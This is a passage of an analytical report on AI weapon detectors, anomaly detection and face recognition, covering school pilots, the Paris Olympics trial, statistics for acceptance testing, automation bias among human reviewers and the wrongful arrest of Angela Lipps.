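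Their most worrying finding is that a detector can learn to recognise places where bad things happened. To test for this, they trained one on ShanghaiTech footage in which six scenes contained only normal behaviour and four contained only abnormal behaviour. On three scenes not used in training, it had an AUC of 94.55 out of 100 and a false-alarm rate of 0.38%. They then tested it on the original ten scenes with the behaviour swapped, so that people behaved normally in the four places where the training footage had shown only abnormal behaviour. The AUC fell to 16.35 and the false-alarm rate rose to 44%.

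An AUC of 16 means that the detector gave the normal frame the higher anomaly score in about 84% of comparisons, which is far worse than guessing. This was a worst case, because place predicted behaviour perfectly in the training footage, and it wouldn't in real footage. But collections of web videos have a milder form of the same problem. They may include a petrol station where a van explodes, but no footage of the same station on a quiet day.

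The researchers could not go back and film normal activity in the places shown in the abnormal training videos, so they used video generators to create it. Starting with a still from an abnormal video, they generated 10 to 16 seconds of people behaving normally in the same setting. The detectors' false-alarm rates were an average of 42 percentage points higher on these clips than on the standard test. The rate for one detector, PEL, rose from 0.5% to 56%.

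Odd details in generated video might set off alarms by themselves, so the rise may overstate the problem. These details probably aren't the whole explanation, because a detector trained on labels that marked exactly when each incident happened did much better on the same videos. Its false-alarm rate was 14%, falling to zero at a stricter threshold. A shopkeeper whose shop looks like the scene of many filmed robberies therefore has reason to ask how a vendor labelled its training footage, though few buyers are likely to.

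### A school that tested first

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania is a rare public example of what can happen when a weapons detector moves from laboratory tests to a school. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, sells a detector called Wi-AI that works without cameras. Sensors near an entrance measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for the disturbance that a gun would cause, even if the gun is inside a bag.

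There is a good case for trying this. Skip Smith, the company's chief executive, argues in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) that a school police officer who learns of a hidden gun can step in before anyone is holding it, which makes a shoot-out less likely. ZeroEyes, which Hempfield already had, can't give that warning because it detects only visible weapons.

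Smith told Reese that laboratory tests had shown 95% accuracy and a 4% false-positive rate. He repeated the figures in CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*, where he called them "great numbers".

A claim of "95% accuracy" is ambiguous. It could refer to the detection rate, in which case the system misses one gun in 20. It could also mean the share of all people judged correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would score higher than 95% on that measure at any school where fewer than one student in 20 carries a gun.

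The 4% figure is clearer, and it already implied many alerts. The superintendent of Chartiers Valley, the first district in the pilot, said a typical high school has 1,000 students arrive within 20 to 25 minutes. At 4%, about 40 of them would set off a false alarm, or nearly two a minute. That rate is far below the one at Baltimore City's Evolv scanners, where about 30% of entries trigger an alert, and guards could manage 40 bag checks. But a Hempfield official had told Reese that part of the system's appeal was that it "really doesn't put any more work on our staff".

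Installation of an AI weapons detector at a Pennsylvania high school began in December 2025. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that the school had switched the system off because it kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much."

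Smith replied that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". The first point is fair, since Reese's article from the previous December describes a testing period, with contracts to follow only if the system met certain performance targets. The environmental explanation is less reassuring, because the product is meant to work at school entrances.

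The company also described its progress differently when it was selling its system. In March 2026, CurvePoint (2026) announced a "new deployment agreement" for four doors at another Pennsylvania high school and said it built the system "specifically for real-world school settings". In November, Smith said the company was "not currently supporting operational deployments". It originally wanted 15 districts for the pilot but found six, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*, which presents the shutdown as a delay.

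Holtzman didn't say how many false alarms there were, and neither he nor Smith said how many test guns the system had missed. Other schools therefore can't learn much from Hempfield about how bad the system was or what caused the problem. The arrangement worked out well for Hempfield itself, which kept its existing walk-through detectors running throughout, found the problem before relying on the new system, and will get its money back.

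### What the action against Evolv covered

Buyers who skip such a test depend on what the vendor tells them. The Federal Trade Commission investigated allegations that Evolv had deceptively advertised how reliably its entry scanners detect weapons, and the case ended in the 2024 settlement. Besides banning unsupported claims, the settlement required Evolv to let schools cancel their contracts, according to Undark. Samuel Levine, who headed the agency's consumer protection bureau, said companies have to back up claims about technology, especially when children's safety is at stake.

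The settlement requires honest advertising but doesn't set a detection rate that scanners must reach, so a company could comply by making vaguer claims and leaving the scanner as it was. It also didn't measure how often the scanners miss weapons. The knife attack at a school in Utica showed that they can miss one, and the school has since gone back to traditional metal detectors.

At least one customer had run a simple test years earlier. Education Week (2023) describes emails, first reported by Vice News, in which officials from one school district warned the Charlotte-Mecklenburg district in North Carolina that they had carried a Glock handgun through the scanners without setting them off. Charlotte-Mecklenburg administrators also complained about long queues and alerts for Chromebook laptops, though the district's chief operations officer said the process had since improved.

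One missed Glock disproves a claim that the scanners always work, but the buyer can't tell from it whether they miss one gun in 50 or half of them. Finding out would take many more walks through the scanner.

### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

France had a chance to collect that kind of evidence nationally. A May 2023 law allowed the authorities to run automated video analysis at large sporting and cultural events and on the transport serving them, starting with the run-up to the 2024 Olympics. The law forbids facial recognition. The software looks for situations defined in advance, such as an intrusion, an abandoned object or a sudden crowd movement, and alerts an operator, who decides what to do (Clubic, *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations*, 2026).

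The independent evaluation of the trial that Parliament had asked for was inconclusive. The French Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house, called the tool interesting but said it was too early to judge. Both favoured a longer trial. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, writes that neither the parliamentarians nor the evaluation committee thought the software had contributed significantly to the security of the Games, which had gone well.

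The Paris police, the rail company SNCF, the transit operator RATP and the town of Cannes, which all used the technology, told senators that it was valuable. Their experience has some weight as evidence, especially on whether the alerts were a nuisance. But operators see the alerts that the software sends and seldom learn about the events it missed, so their approval is poor evidence about the miss rate.

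Performance also seems to have depended on what the software was looking for. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* quotes Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie, a senator who opposed extending the trial, as saying that the software didn't work on crowd movements or weapons and was uneven on abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software indispensable and said it had proved itself in several situations. De la Gontrie's summary came from one side of a debate, but it is more useful than Nuñez's because it separates easy and hard tasks, which a single figure for "the system" would combine.

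The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament extended it to the end of 2027, and a law of August 2026 extended it again to the end of 2030 and widened it to certain buildings open to the public. The Constitutional Council upheld almost all of that law, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a critical account by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. Clubic reports that the Council added a three-month limit on each authorisation at sites under permanent threat, after which it has to be renewed.

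It was reasonable to extend an inconclusive trial once, but more time helps only if somebody uses it to collect the data that was missing the first time. France can test several of these tasks without waiting for real events. Officials could leave 200 bags in stations over a few weeks and record how many the software found and how quickly. Crowd surges are harder to stage safely, so a longer trial makes more sense for those.

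### Guns found and shootings prevented

Some systems have found real guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where AI detection identified six real firearms. Evolv's scanners found a loaded gun in a student's backpack, and ZeroEyes also claims detections. These cases show that the technology can detect guns, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents shootings.

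Most guns that students bring to school are never fired there. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district found 31 firearms on students in the 2021–22 school year, before it installed its scanners. Reese reports that the K-12 School Shooting Database counted 336 school shootings nationwide in 2024, including cases in which someone only brandished a gun or a stray bullet hit school property. If one district finds 31 guns in a year, the country's schools must contain many times more guns than shooters. Taking a gun from a teenager is worth doing anyway, but only a small share of such finds can have stopped a shooting.

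The Charlotte-Mecklenburg figure also shows that staff find guns without AI, through searches and tips from other students. A district would need to know that nobody else would have noticed a gun before crediting the software with finding it. It could record who or what raised the first warning in each case, which would take almost no extra work.

Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told StateScoop that weapon detection software had been an "abysmal failure", partly because of false alarms and partly because it makes people feel safer than they are. He also argued that even when it detects a weapon, there isn't enough time to act. That argument is convincing for a camera that detects a drawn gun seconds before the first shot, but less so for a scanner that finds a gun in a bag at the start of the school day, when a guard is standing next to it.

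Better statistics won't soon show whether the software reduces incidents. The country has about 100,000 public schools and 336 incidents a year, or roughly one for every 300 schools. At that rate, Omnilert's 600 schools would have about two a year, or ten in five years. If the software halved that number, there would be five, but chance would produce a total that low about one time in 15 even if the software had no effect. Schools that buy the software may also have been more dangerous than average before they bought it, which would hide some of the benefit.

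The lack of evidence that these systems prevent shootings isn't evidence that they fail to. Without that evidence, a school has to justify the purchase by things it can measure, such as whether the system detects a gun on the school's own cameras, how fast warnings arrive and how often they are wrong.

### An acceptance test for one site

Suppose a school with 100 cameras is considering a gun detector. Before anyone switches it on, the school and the vendor should agree in writing on what counts as a correct alert. For example, the alert might have to reach the responder's phone within ten seconds of the gun entering the building. They should also agree on the threshold the vendor will use and the results that would lead the school to reject the system, because both sides will be tempted to change the pass mark once they have seen the figures.

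Staged trials measure misses, the guns a system fails to detect. Actors carry inert training guns through the building on an evening when it is empty and the police know about the exercise. The trials should vary the type of gun, the lighting, the actors' clothes and the way they hold the weapon. Some actors should carry objects that have set off false alerts in real systems, including umbrellas, phones, water bottles and a clarinet.

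The number of walks determines how precisely the school can estimate the miss rate. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* walks is (1 − *m*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, so if the system misses none of 60 walks, the school can be 95% confident that the miss rate on such walks is below about 5%. If it misses six of the 60, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. At five minutes each, 60 walks take five hours.

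The calculation assumes that each walk is an independent test. Sixty walks by the same actor past the same camera would provide a lot of information about detection on that camera, but very little about detection across the school. It is better to choose routes at random from an entrance to a classroom or the cafeteria, including parts of the building that no camera covers. Suppose the software runs on a quarter of the cameras and catches 90% of the guns that appear on them. It may then catch only about 22% of guns in the building as a whole. The vendor can fairly say that the software worked on the cameras it had, but the school needs to know the detection rate for the whole building.

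**Silent running** measures false alarms. The system monitors the school on ordinary days, but its alerts go only to the people running the test, and nobody responds unless a person can see a real danger. The team should log alerts both before and after any human review, since a vendor's reviewers may be removing most of the mistakes.

A test can reveal a high false-alarm rate quickly. In Baltimore County, where the software seems to have flagged about 140 images a day across the district, one day would have been enough. Establishing a low rate takes much longer. If false alarms come at random at an average rate of *r* an hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So *T* hours without a false alarm rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/*T* an hour. To show that it averages less than one false alarm a week, the system has to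 run for 3 × 168 = 504 hours, or three weeks, without one. If any occur, the test has to last longer.

| False alarms during the test | Weeks needed to show a rate below one a week |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17.0 |

A school that wants less than one false alarm a year would have to test the system for three years without one, which is impractical. A district with 50 schools could pool their results and get three school years of testing, or 540 school days, in 11 days. But pooling gives only the average, which could hide one very bad school. And 11 days in September won't include snow, a fancy-dress day or a school play with prop rifles. It is safer to run the test for a whole term and schedule some of those occasions during it.

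Silent running provides almost no evidence about missed guns, because a gun will probably not appear during the trial. Fights, falls and intruders are common enough that a silent run can help show how often a system misses them. Staff can log incidents without seeing the alerts, then compare their log with the alerts at the end. They should also review some randomly chosen hours of footage to look for events that both they and the software missed.

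**Updates** can make earlier test results unreliable. A vendor may change the model or the threshold remotely, and the new version may do worse on cameras where the old one did well. If the school records its staged walks, it can run each new version on the same footage and compare the results, much as the National Physical Laboratory ran a second face recognition product on the video from its first trial. The school should not share that footage with the vendor, because a model trained on it could pass easily, as the detector in the ShanghaiTech experiment might have done if it had been tested on its training data.

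Tests on recordings can't detect a dirty lens, a camera turned to face a wall or a slow network that delays the alert. A dozen live walks past the cameras each term would catch most of those faults. After any change to the threshold, the count of quiet hours restarts at zero.

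## Human verification and over-reliance

An acceptance test shows how the software performs, but vendors also sell a human check. ZeroEyes and Omnilert both argue that false alarms matter less because a trained person looks at each one before anyone responds. For this check to make alerts safe, four things have to be true:

1. The reviewer can see the error in the pictures on the screen.
2. The reviewer has enough time and information to judge.
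3. The reviewer and the software make mistakes independently, so they rarely both fail on the same alert.
4. The reviewer's decision settles what happens next.

At Kenwood High School, the safety staff's decision to cancel the alert didn't determine what happened, because police still came. The other three conditions concern the quality of the judgement, which can be poor even when everyone follows it.

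### What a good reviewer achieves

Suppose the software sends a reviewer 1,000 false alarms and one real threat. The reviewer clears 99% of false alarms and passes on 95% of real threats. On average, 10 false alarms and 0.95 real threats get through, so 8.7% of the alerts passed on are real (0.95 / 10.95), compared with 0.1% without the reviewer.

This improvement is large enough to change the right response. With the invented costs used earlier, sending armed police made sense only if the chance of a real threat was above 4.8%. The chance is far below that for an unreviewed alert, but above it for one that this reviewer has approved. This result depends heavily on the reviewer's skill, though.

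| False alarms the reviewer clears | False dispatches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40 | 2.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 49% |

A reviewer who clears 96% of false alarms sends police to four times as many as one who clears 99%. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's reviewers removed 96% of what the software flagged, which suggests that 99% is a demanding standard. The comparison is inexact, because the reviewers may have been right to forward some of the remaining 4%, such as alerts about realistic replicas.

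A reviewer can't catch a gun that the software has missed, and will sometimes reject a real one. If the software detects 90% of guns and the reviewer confirms 95% of those, together they detect 85.5%. The human check raises the miss rate from 10% to 14.5%, which may be acceptable in exchange for a hundredfold cut in false dispatches.

### When one picture misleads both

The calculation assumes that every false alarm is equally easy for the reviewer to clear. A reviewer can recognize an umbrella in good light at a glance, but a dark shape in a blurred hand may be impossible to identify.

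Suppose 900 of the 1,000 false alarms are clear pictures and 100 are blurred. The reviewer correctly dismisses 99.9% of the clear ones but only half of the blurred ones. About 51 false alarms get through, nearly all of them blurred, and precision falls to 1.8%. A vendor who tested this reviewer only on clear pictures would report a success rate of 99.9%.

Adding another reviewer may not help much. If the 50 blurred pictures that got through would look like guns to almost anybody, a colleague who sees the same pictures will approve most of them too. A view of the person from another camera would help more. If it lets the colleague dismiss 90% of the 50, only about five remain, and precision rises to about 15%.

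Reviewers at the vendors approved the false alerts triggered by the clarinet in Oviedo and the bag of chips at Kenwood, so in each case a person repeated the software's mistake on the same image. Two cases aren't enough to establish how often reviewers fail, but they suggest that reviewers are more likely than usual to misjudge an image that the software has misjudged.

Face recognition makes this problem worse. People recognise friends and relatives well, even in poor photographs. Experiments show that they are worse at matching strangers' faces, though they tend to assume they are equally good at both. Even passport officers make frequent mistakes. Checking a face match is also harder than comparing two random strangers, because the software has already searched its list for the most similar face. If the match is wrong, the reviewer is probably looking at two people who resemble each other.

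### Time and information

Speed is part of what customers pay for, so a gun reviewer may have only a few seconds to decide.

Suppose someone reviewing gun alerts spent 20 more seconds on each one and cut the false dispatches from ten to five. Under the invented costs, five needless armed responses total 2,500 units and failing to respond to a real threat is 10,000, so the delay is worthwhile unless it loses more than about a quarter of the benefit of responding. The delay could easily lose all of that benefit in an attack as short as the one at Antioch, but might lose very little if the camera has spotted a man with a rifle at the far end of a car park.

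Customers can choose different delays for different responses. The vendor could call the school's front desk immediately, and call the police only after the reviewer has watched for longer.

More time doesn't help a reviewer if the video doesn't contain the answer. A reviewer in another state can watch a man with a pistol for a minute without learning that he is a plain-clothes officer. Someone who can ask questions has a great advantage. When live facial recognition flags a passer-by in London, an officer can stop the person, ask for a name and look at a bank card. The BBC reported that the Metropolitan Police had about ten false alerts in a year, none of which led to an arrest. This is good evidence that a human check can work, although an innocent person may still have to prove their identity to a police officer.

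### Following, ignoring and not looking

People can rely on automated systems too much or too little, and researchers have separate names for the ways this happens.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. A reviewer with this bias sees a clarinet, doubts that it is a gun, and approves the alert anyway because the software labelled it "gun". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish between errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. A guard who sees a rifle on a monitor but waits for the software to confirm it has made an error of omission.

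Complacency is a failure to check. A complacent reviewer approves the clarinet alert without looking at the image properly, usually because the last few hundred alerts gave no trouble. A sharper image won't help that reviewer, though it might help one who looks and has doubts.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes over-reliance in the 2003 accidents in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people. An automated aid had made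 an identification error, and the organisation's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

A person who agrees with a machine's mistake isn't necessarily biased. If a certain kind of alert is correct 95% of the time and the reviewer has no other information, following it is sensible, even though it will be a mistake one time in 20. To show bias, a researcher has to give people enough information to spot the machine's error and then see whether they still follow the machine.

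### Experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants practised five times with feedback, then judged ten pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, about as long as some alert reviewers get.

After most of their answers, participants received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being tested. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

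Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. How often they changed them after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

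The pattern is plausible, but the estimate for the most knowledgeable people is based on only 25 of about 9,000 participants, those who answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. The main measure also counts every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or created one, so a 25% rate doesn't by itself show more automation bias than a 16% rate.

Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI used the algorithm's advice well only about 50% of the time when it could correct a mistake or lead them into one. Those with more background did so nearly 70% of the time.

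People who were better at the task were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. It's reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to trust their own answers.

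Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier pictures, which showed enough for participants to work out the answer themselves.

| | Young public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
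| Average share of practice pictures right | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If reviewers of gun alerts followed the software's mistakes as often as the cadets did, about 83 of the 1,000 false alarms would pass review instead of ten, and precision would be about 1%. This estimate is crude because professional reviewers have more experience than the cadets, and a clear picture of an umbrella is easier to judge than a half-hidden aircraft. But the cadets were capable, had been trained and could check the answer for themselves, and they still accepted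 some wrong advice.

The experiment doesn't establish that military training caused the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, took the survey three years later, when people knew more about AI, and were volunteers from a selective academy. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

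They also conclude that both groups ignored correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. This measure may overstate algorithm aversion, because the number of trials counted is about what one would expect if it included all the easier pictures with AI advice, not just those in which the advice contradicted the participant. People whose first answer was correct would then count as rejecting correct advice, though they had nothing to change. Cadets were better at the task, so they would have agreed with the correct advice from the start more often, and the nearly equal rates could hide a real difference in aversion between the groups.

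The cadets switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in real life if the claim were true. But in the experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting the adviser more when it was described as well tested. A vendor that exaggerates its testing could therefore lead even careful reviewers to rely too much on its product.

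### Rare threats and frequent false alarms

Unlike the participants in these experiments, people who review gun detections almost never see what they are looking for. In Baltimore County, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's detections required a call to the police. A reviewer who examined 100 detections a day would see one of those no more than about once every five working weeks.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each image is no harder to search. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in laboratory searches that imitate the X-ray screening of luggage. When people expect to find nothing, they stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before they report a target.

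Demanding stronger evidence makes sense for a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible. With 1,000 false alarms for each real threat, a reviewer who always answers "no gun" is right 99.9% of the time. They can do better only by answering "gun" when a real threat is more than 1,000 times as likely as a false alarm to produce the picture. But missing a gunman is much worse than sending police needlessly. With the invented costs of 10,000 for a missed gunman and 500 for a needless dispatch, the reviewer should require a ratio of only 1,000 × 500 / 10,000 = 50. A reviewer who aims to be right rather than to limit harm will therefore dismiss some threats that they should have reported.

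Real reviewers also feel pressure to approve alerts when lives may be at stake, and the clarinet case suggests that this pressure can be stronger than the habit of expecting no gun. Laboratory results on rare targets are therefore a good reason to measure how many guns reviewers miss, but they can't be used to estimate that number, because laboratory participants have much less at stake when they are wrong.

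Guards and others further down the chain may stop taking alerts seriously after enough false ones. This cry-wolf effect is partly rational. A guard who starts with no idea how reliable the alerts are, and then sees *n* false alarms in a row, should put the chance that the next alert is real at roughly 1 / (*n* + 2). That is 8% after ten false alarms and 1% after 100.

Expecting another false alarm is then accurate, but it is a mistake to skip a quick check because the alert is probably false. In the earlier example, looking in a bag was worthwhile if the chance of a weapon was above 0.01%, and a guard would need to see about 10,000 false alarms in a row before their estimate fell that low. Trust can also fall further than a system's record justifies. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after seeing it fail, even if it was usually highly reliable.

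A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking is tiring, and people who check a very reliable system rarely find anything to correct.

Better software can still be worth having, but some of the gain may be lost if reviewers become less careful. Suppose half of one system's alerts are wrong and its reviewers catch 95% of the errors, leaving 2.5% of alerts wrong and uncaught. A better system gets only 5% of its alerts wrong, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 60% of the errors, leaving 2%. The final error rate falls by only a fifth, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors.

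After months of false alerts triggered by umbrellas, the same guard may ignore alerts yet still assume that the corridor is empty when the system hasn't raised one.

### The jailing of Angela Lipps

A wrong face match led to a woman being jailed in 2025, although a detective, prosecutors and a judge had all had a chance to question it first. Police were searching for a suspect after a crime, not responding to a live alert, but they also had to check a machine's output about a person.

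In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity documents to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. According to the lawsuit described in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the documents through face recognition software. The software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* reports that the software came from Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photographs taken from the internet.

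West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that their colleagues had also searched with surveillance photographs from the banks. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, points out that the photograph on a fake document may not show the person using it. The software may therefore have matched the photograph correctly and still led police to the wrong woman, if the fraudster had used somebody else's picture.

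The detectives did some checking. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months*, court documents show they judged that Lipps resembled the woman in the bank footage in facial features, body type and hairstyle. An earlier Biometric Update article says the officer in charge appears to have made basic comparisons with her social media accounts and driving licence photograph. The lawsuit claims that the two women differ in face, build and tattoos.

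Even a careful comparison would have added little evidence, because the software had chosen Lipps for her resemblance to a picture linked to the suspect. Suppose a match has an even chance of being right, and a detective says "yes, that looks like her" for 95% of correct matches. If the wrong candidates were random strangers, the detective might say yes to only 1% of them, and a yes would raise the chance that the match is right from 50% to 99%. But if the wrong candidates are lookalikes, the detective might say yes to 80% of them, and a yes would raise that chance only to 54%.

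Her bank records, unlike a face match, could be checked by someone who wasn't good at recognising faces. Suppose 90% of innocent people in her position would have records that placed them at home on the days of the crimes, and only 1% of guilty people would. Finding such records would cut a 50% chance of guilt to about 1%.

A North Dakota judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July while she was babysitting. She reached North Dakota 108 days later. On 12 December, prosecutors told the detective that her lawyer had produced evidence that might clear her, including bank records that placed her in Tennessee. The detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed on 23 December to dismiss the charges, and she left jail the next day. A&E reports her claim that a five-minute conversation with a detective was enough to get her released.

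*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) and several other reports say she spent six months in jail, but the dates add up to 163 days, a little over five months. Probation violations in an unrelated matter may account for some of that time, since Gulf News says court records link them to part of her detention in Tennessee. They don't complicate her last 55 days in the same way, which she spent in North Dakota on the fraud charges.

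Zibolski at first defended the department by pointing out that prosecutors had approved the charges and a judge had issued the warrant, according to KVRR's *Moorhead attorney hired to determine if lawsuit will be filed*. But the judge reviewed the results of the detective's investigation, and prosecutors presumably did too, so they could not easily have noticed a mistaken assumption about which photographs police had searched with, or seen a bank record that nobody had requested.

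West Fargo's police had the same lead but brought no charges, saying they didn't have enough evidence. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports the lawsuit's claim that a West Fargo investigator considered Lipps as a suspect and declined to seek a warrant. If that is true, a human check stopped the error in one city, because the investigator treated the match as a reason to look for evidence and went no further when there wasn't enough.

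Fargo disputes the claim that its detective relied on the match alone. In its answer to the lawsuit, the city says investigators also used other methods, and denies that the detective presented Lipps as positively identified or did no further work. The city admits that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. In December 2026, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* reported that the city had asked for the case to be dismissed. No court has yet decided whether the detective did anything wrong. But the department's interim chief has told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete", and the records that helped clear Lipps existed before her arrest.

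The ACLU of Georgia includes her in a list of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition, in cities including Detroit, Phoenix and New York. Because the arrests happened in several cities, they are hard to blame on one careless department. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out the searches that led police to the right person.

### Remedies

Having people judge before they see the AI's answer doesn't fully prevent over-reliance. In the aircraft experiments, every participant judged first, and some still abandoned a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Judging first may still help, since people can't follow advice they haven't received, but the experiments don't show whether it does because they had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start.

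Reviewers of gun alerts can't easily judge an image before knowing the software's verdict, because they see only images it has flagged. The vendor could hide the software's box and label for the first few seconds and ask what the person is holding, instead of asking the reviewer to confirm a gun. It could also mix in unflagged images, so that an image on the screen would no longer imply an alert. Reviewing the extra images would take time, so this suits a quiet night shift better than a busy morning.

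Face matches are better suited to human verification. A detective could show a colleague the bank footage and six photographs, one of the software's candidate and five of other people who look similar, and ask which of them, if any, is the woman in the footage. The colleague must not know which one the software picked. Someone who guesses will pick the candidate one time in six, so choosing her is some evidence that the match is right, while failing to choose her suggests that it may be wrong.

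**Seeded test alerts** are staged pictures of guns that the vendor mixes in with the real alerts. Airports do the same with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Adding ten test guns to a shift of 200 ordinary alerts would put a gun in nearly 5% of the pictures, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking and should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

The tests also measure how often reviewers miss guns, which the vendor can't measure from ordinary work. If reviewers miss none of 300 test guns, the vendor can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1% of guns like those. The vendor should also include harmless objects that are easily mistaken for guns, such as a clarinet held like a rifle, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by approving everything.

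Test alerts carry some risk. A reviewer who expects frequent guns may approve more false alarms, and one who suspects a test may respond slowly to a real attack. The vendor also has to ensure that a test never reaches the police. These problems seem manageable, and seeding has the advantage that its effect can be measured by whether reviewers' scores improve.

**Showing uncertainty** can help if the reviewer understands the number. Saying that one in 1,000 recent alerts from this camera network involved a gun would be more useful than showing a confidence score, which people tend to misread. But a reviewer who sees that figure on every alert may stop expecting guns, so combining the figure with test alerts is safer.

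Experiments suggest that the effect of such information varies. Describing the adviser as extensively tested nearly doubled how often cadets switched, but in Horowitz and Kahn's analysis it raised the rate among the general public by less than two percentage points. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to examine the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

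Written warnings alone seem to be a weak safeguard. Lipps says in her lawsuit that vendors of face recognition software already attach disclaimers telling police to corroborate any lead, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Police can agree with a disclaimer and still think that comparing two photographs counts as corroboration.

**Training** has some support from the West Point comparison, but the cadets differed from the public in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive. The larger survey also suggests that a one-hour introduction could increase automation bias, if people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it more than people with none. That is a guess, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already knew different amounts and didn't teach anyone. A department could test this by giving half its staff the course first,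 then testing everyone on the same set of right and wrong alerts.

Practice at identifying objects in images seems more useful to reviewers than general lessons about AI. In the aircraft recognition task, people who recognised the aircraft well changed their answers less often after AI advice. Similarly, a reviewer who has reviewed hundreds of pictures of umbrellas, phones and pistols has an independent basis for disagreeing with the software. Practice works only with feedback, so someone has to tell reviewers what each object turned out to be.

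Fargo's temporary directive includes training, restricts searches to the criminal investigation division, requires review by recognised state or federal bodies, and has staff report every submission to a commander each month, according to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*. These measures should prevent a repeat of the confusion over which photographs police had used in their searches. They would help less when the software matches an innocent person who closely resembles the suspect, because a trained examiner might approve that match too.

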